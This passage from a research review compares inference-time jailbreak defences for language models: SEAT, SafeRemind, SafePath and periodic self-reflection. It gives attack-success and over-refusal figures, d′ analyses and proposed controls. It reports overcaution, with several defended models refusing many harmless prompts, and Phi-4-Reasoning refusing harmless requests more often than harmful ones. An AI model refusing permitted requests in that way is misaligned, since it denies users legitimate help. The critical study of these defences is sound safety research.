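S = 0.8 × exp(−γR) + 0.2 × exp(−0.3 × (R − mean) / SD)

SEAT computes the mean and standard deviation over the four versions, and γ is a constant. If S falls below 0.75 for all four, SEAT refuses. Otherwise it returns the version with the highest final S.

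With γ = 1, a version of average risk crosses the threshold when R exceeds about 0.37. Starting from R = 0, one token with the maximum risk of 1 raises R to only 0.2, and three such tokens in a row are needed to cross the threshold.

On Vicuna, SEAT held the average success rate of four attacks to 2%, the same as SafeDecoding. It refused 3% of harmless XSTest prompts and 9% of OR-Bench prompts, while SafeDecoding refused 62% and 100%. Smoothing contributes to SEAT's lower refusal rates. In SEAT without the term that compares responses, adding smoothing cut refusals from 93% to 41% on XSTest and from 85% to 65% on OR-Bench, but raised average attack success from 1% to 5%.

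SEAT's low refusal rates are hard to explain fully. Vicuna refused 96% of the OR-Bench prompts under a rival defence that only blocks unusually worded prompts, and so should leave most harmless ones alone. It is unclear how SEAT could bring that figure down to 9%, because it only chooses among tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The keyword search used to identify refusals would miss evasive or garbled answers. A weakness of the attack results is that the safety classifier that judged them belongs to the same family as the reward model that guides SEAT, although an unrelated judge also gave the responses low harm scores.

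Tan and colleagues also prove that smoothing gives a tighter bound on attack success. But the bound requires a threshold below the average risk of harmful requests, which they measured at 0.72, compared with 0.43 for harmless ones. By their formula, SEAT would have to average over at least 71 tokens to keep false refusals to 5%, even if it checked each response only once. Its smoothing is equivalent to averaging over about nine tokens, so the theorem provides no guarantee at these settings.

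SEAT took 25% longer than ordinary generation on a mix of mostly harmless requests. It scores every position, so it is a small intervention only in that it doesn't retrain the model.

### A reminder when the model seems sure

SafeRemind applies the idea of a branching point most directly. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces this method for reasoning models. After each line break in the thinking trace, the software computes the entropy of the next token. It inserts a reminder if the entropy is below 0.5 and the trace doesn't already contain one. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.5 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 80% and 20%.

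Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is committing to a decision, which is the reverse of looking for forks where the model is uncertain. They labelled the paragraphs of 87 traces and found that entropy averaged 1.30 just before the model questioned whether a request was safe, compared with 1.47 for the other categories. They infer that the model tends to question safety after it has committed to some line of reasoning.

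A simpler explanation is that such paragraphs start with predictable words. If a model nearly always begins them with "Wait", the entropy just before "Wait" will be low even if the final decision is still open.

The reminder is also more forceful than its name suggests. It includes a question about whether the request is harmful, a list of 14 kinds of prohibited content, and the statement "I must not respond" if any of them applies. The list closely follows the categories of Llama Guard, the classifier Kim and colleagues used to judge the responses.

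On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeRemind cut harmful responses from 55% to 9.5% on HarmBench and from 47% to 10% on JailbreakBench. The table compares the results of inserting the same reminder at different places. The last three rows are variants of the entropy rule that still allow at most one reminder.

| Placement | Harmful responses, JailbreakBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
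|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 47% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 14% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Fixed place in the thinking trace | 0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 1% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Entropy below 0.5 (SafeRemind) | 10% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 6% | 27.2% | — |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 10% | 24.4% | — |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 14% | 18.4% | — |

SafeRemind preserved mathematical ability much better than the fixed placements did, but the evidence that its timing matters for safety is weak. When the rule was reversed, so that the reminder appeared when entropy was above 0.5, the harmful-response rate was the same and the model refused 13 more of 250 harmless prompts. With the reversed rule and a threshold of 1.0, the model gave four more harmful responses out of 100 and refused two fewer harmless prompts. These differences are small, so low entropy may have little to do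 with SafeRemind's success.

The over-refusal figures may be too high, because the keyword list counts any answer containing "illegal" as a refusal. That word could easily appear in a full answer to a question about what kind of drug crack is.

### An independent comparison

Ri and colleagues tested SafeRemind and two other methods on their difficult sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The version of SafePath they used starts every thinking trace with "Let's think about safety first." Periodic self-reflection pauses every 32 tokens and has the model classify the text so far as harmful or not. If the model classifies it as harmful, the software discards the last 32 tokens and tries again, up to a limit. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate and then the over-refusal rate.

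| Model | No defence | Periodic self-reflection | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 86.9%, 6.1% | 80.8%, 11.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 38.0%, 43.5% | 32.5%, 44.9% | 30.7%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 32.7%, 70.6% | 33.3%, 70.4% | 31.9%, 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 44.9% | 29.8%, 42.7% | 21.3%, 49.2% | 22.5%, 48.8% |

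On Olmo, SafeRemind more than halved the harmful-response rate and more than doubled the over-refusal rate. It had little effect on Qwen3-8B. On Phi-4-Reasoning, all three methods led the model to refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods either trade one error for the other or have little effect. A standard measure from signal detection theory can separate greater caution from better judgement:

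d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If a model refuses whenever some internal score passes a threshold, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. A value of 0 means that the model refuses both groups equally often. The published rates give these values:

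| Model | No defence | Periodic self-reflection | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By this measure, all three methods improved Olmo's discrimination somewhat and made Phi's worse. SafeRemind mostly shifted the threshold in the other two models. SafePath, which uses no trigger, did about as well as SafeRemind or better in every model.

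The comparison doesn't fully replicate SafeRemind, however. Ri and colleagues used a milder reminder, "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?", and allowed up to three per response. They also changed the trigger. Their software inserted the reminder when a token's entropy fell below

μ − 1.5σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy over a window of ten tokens. Entropy can't be negative, so the rule can't fire when this threshold is. In a simplified case where each token's entropy is either zero or some fixed amount, at least seven of the ten tokens must be uncertain before the threshold rises above zero. Only about a fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B's maths reasoning had high entropy. The reminder may therefore have appeared rarely in that model, which would help explain the small effect.

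The text of the thinking trace also shifted between refusal and compliance less often. On Olmo, all three methods reduced these shifts by more than 60%, including those that significantly changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues interpret this as suppressed deliberation. It could also mean that the inserted text determined earlier whether the model would refuse or comply, which would be fine if the result was correct.

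### Would a random position work as well?

A method can look precise in its own paper because the test model rarely refuses harmless prompts to begin with. A similar increase in the odds of refusal can be a serious failure on a model that refuses them more often. In the original SafeRemind experiment, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.4% to 19.2%, which multiplied the odds of refusal by about 5. On Phi-4-Reasoning, the odds rose by a smaller factor, about 4, but the refusal rate rose from 38.5% to 70.4%.

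SafeRemind still needs a control that inserts the same reminder at random positions. For each response in which SafeRemind inserts a reminder, researchers would generate another with the reminder after a randomly chosen line break. The random positions would have to be equally early on average, since an early reminder can influence more of the reasoning. If both error rates stayed the same, the entropy trigger would add nothing, and the benefit would come from the words of the reminder. The reversed entropy rule comes close to this test, but it may also have changed how early the reminders appeared and how many responses got one.

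A trigger that fired mostly on harmful requests could also improve discrimination between harmful and harmless ones, even if the reminder's exact position in the response didn't matter. Testing this requires a second control that inserts reminders into randomly chosen responses at the same overall rate. There is little reason to expect a trigger based on low entropy alone to be this selective, since a model can be just as sure of its next word in a recipe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a more promising trigger, which inserts a short reminder when the reasoning turns harmful, and reports that this is needed only in the first few steps.

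A third control would be a neutral sentence of the same length, like "Hi" in the D-STT experiment, because any interruption may disturb an attack. However, sentences researchers insert into a model's reasoning often have little effect. All of these comparisons need to test each method at several settings, because you can't tell from a single pair of error rates whether one method is better or just more cautious.
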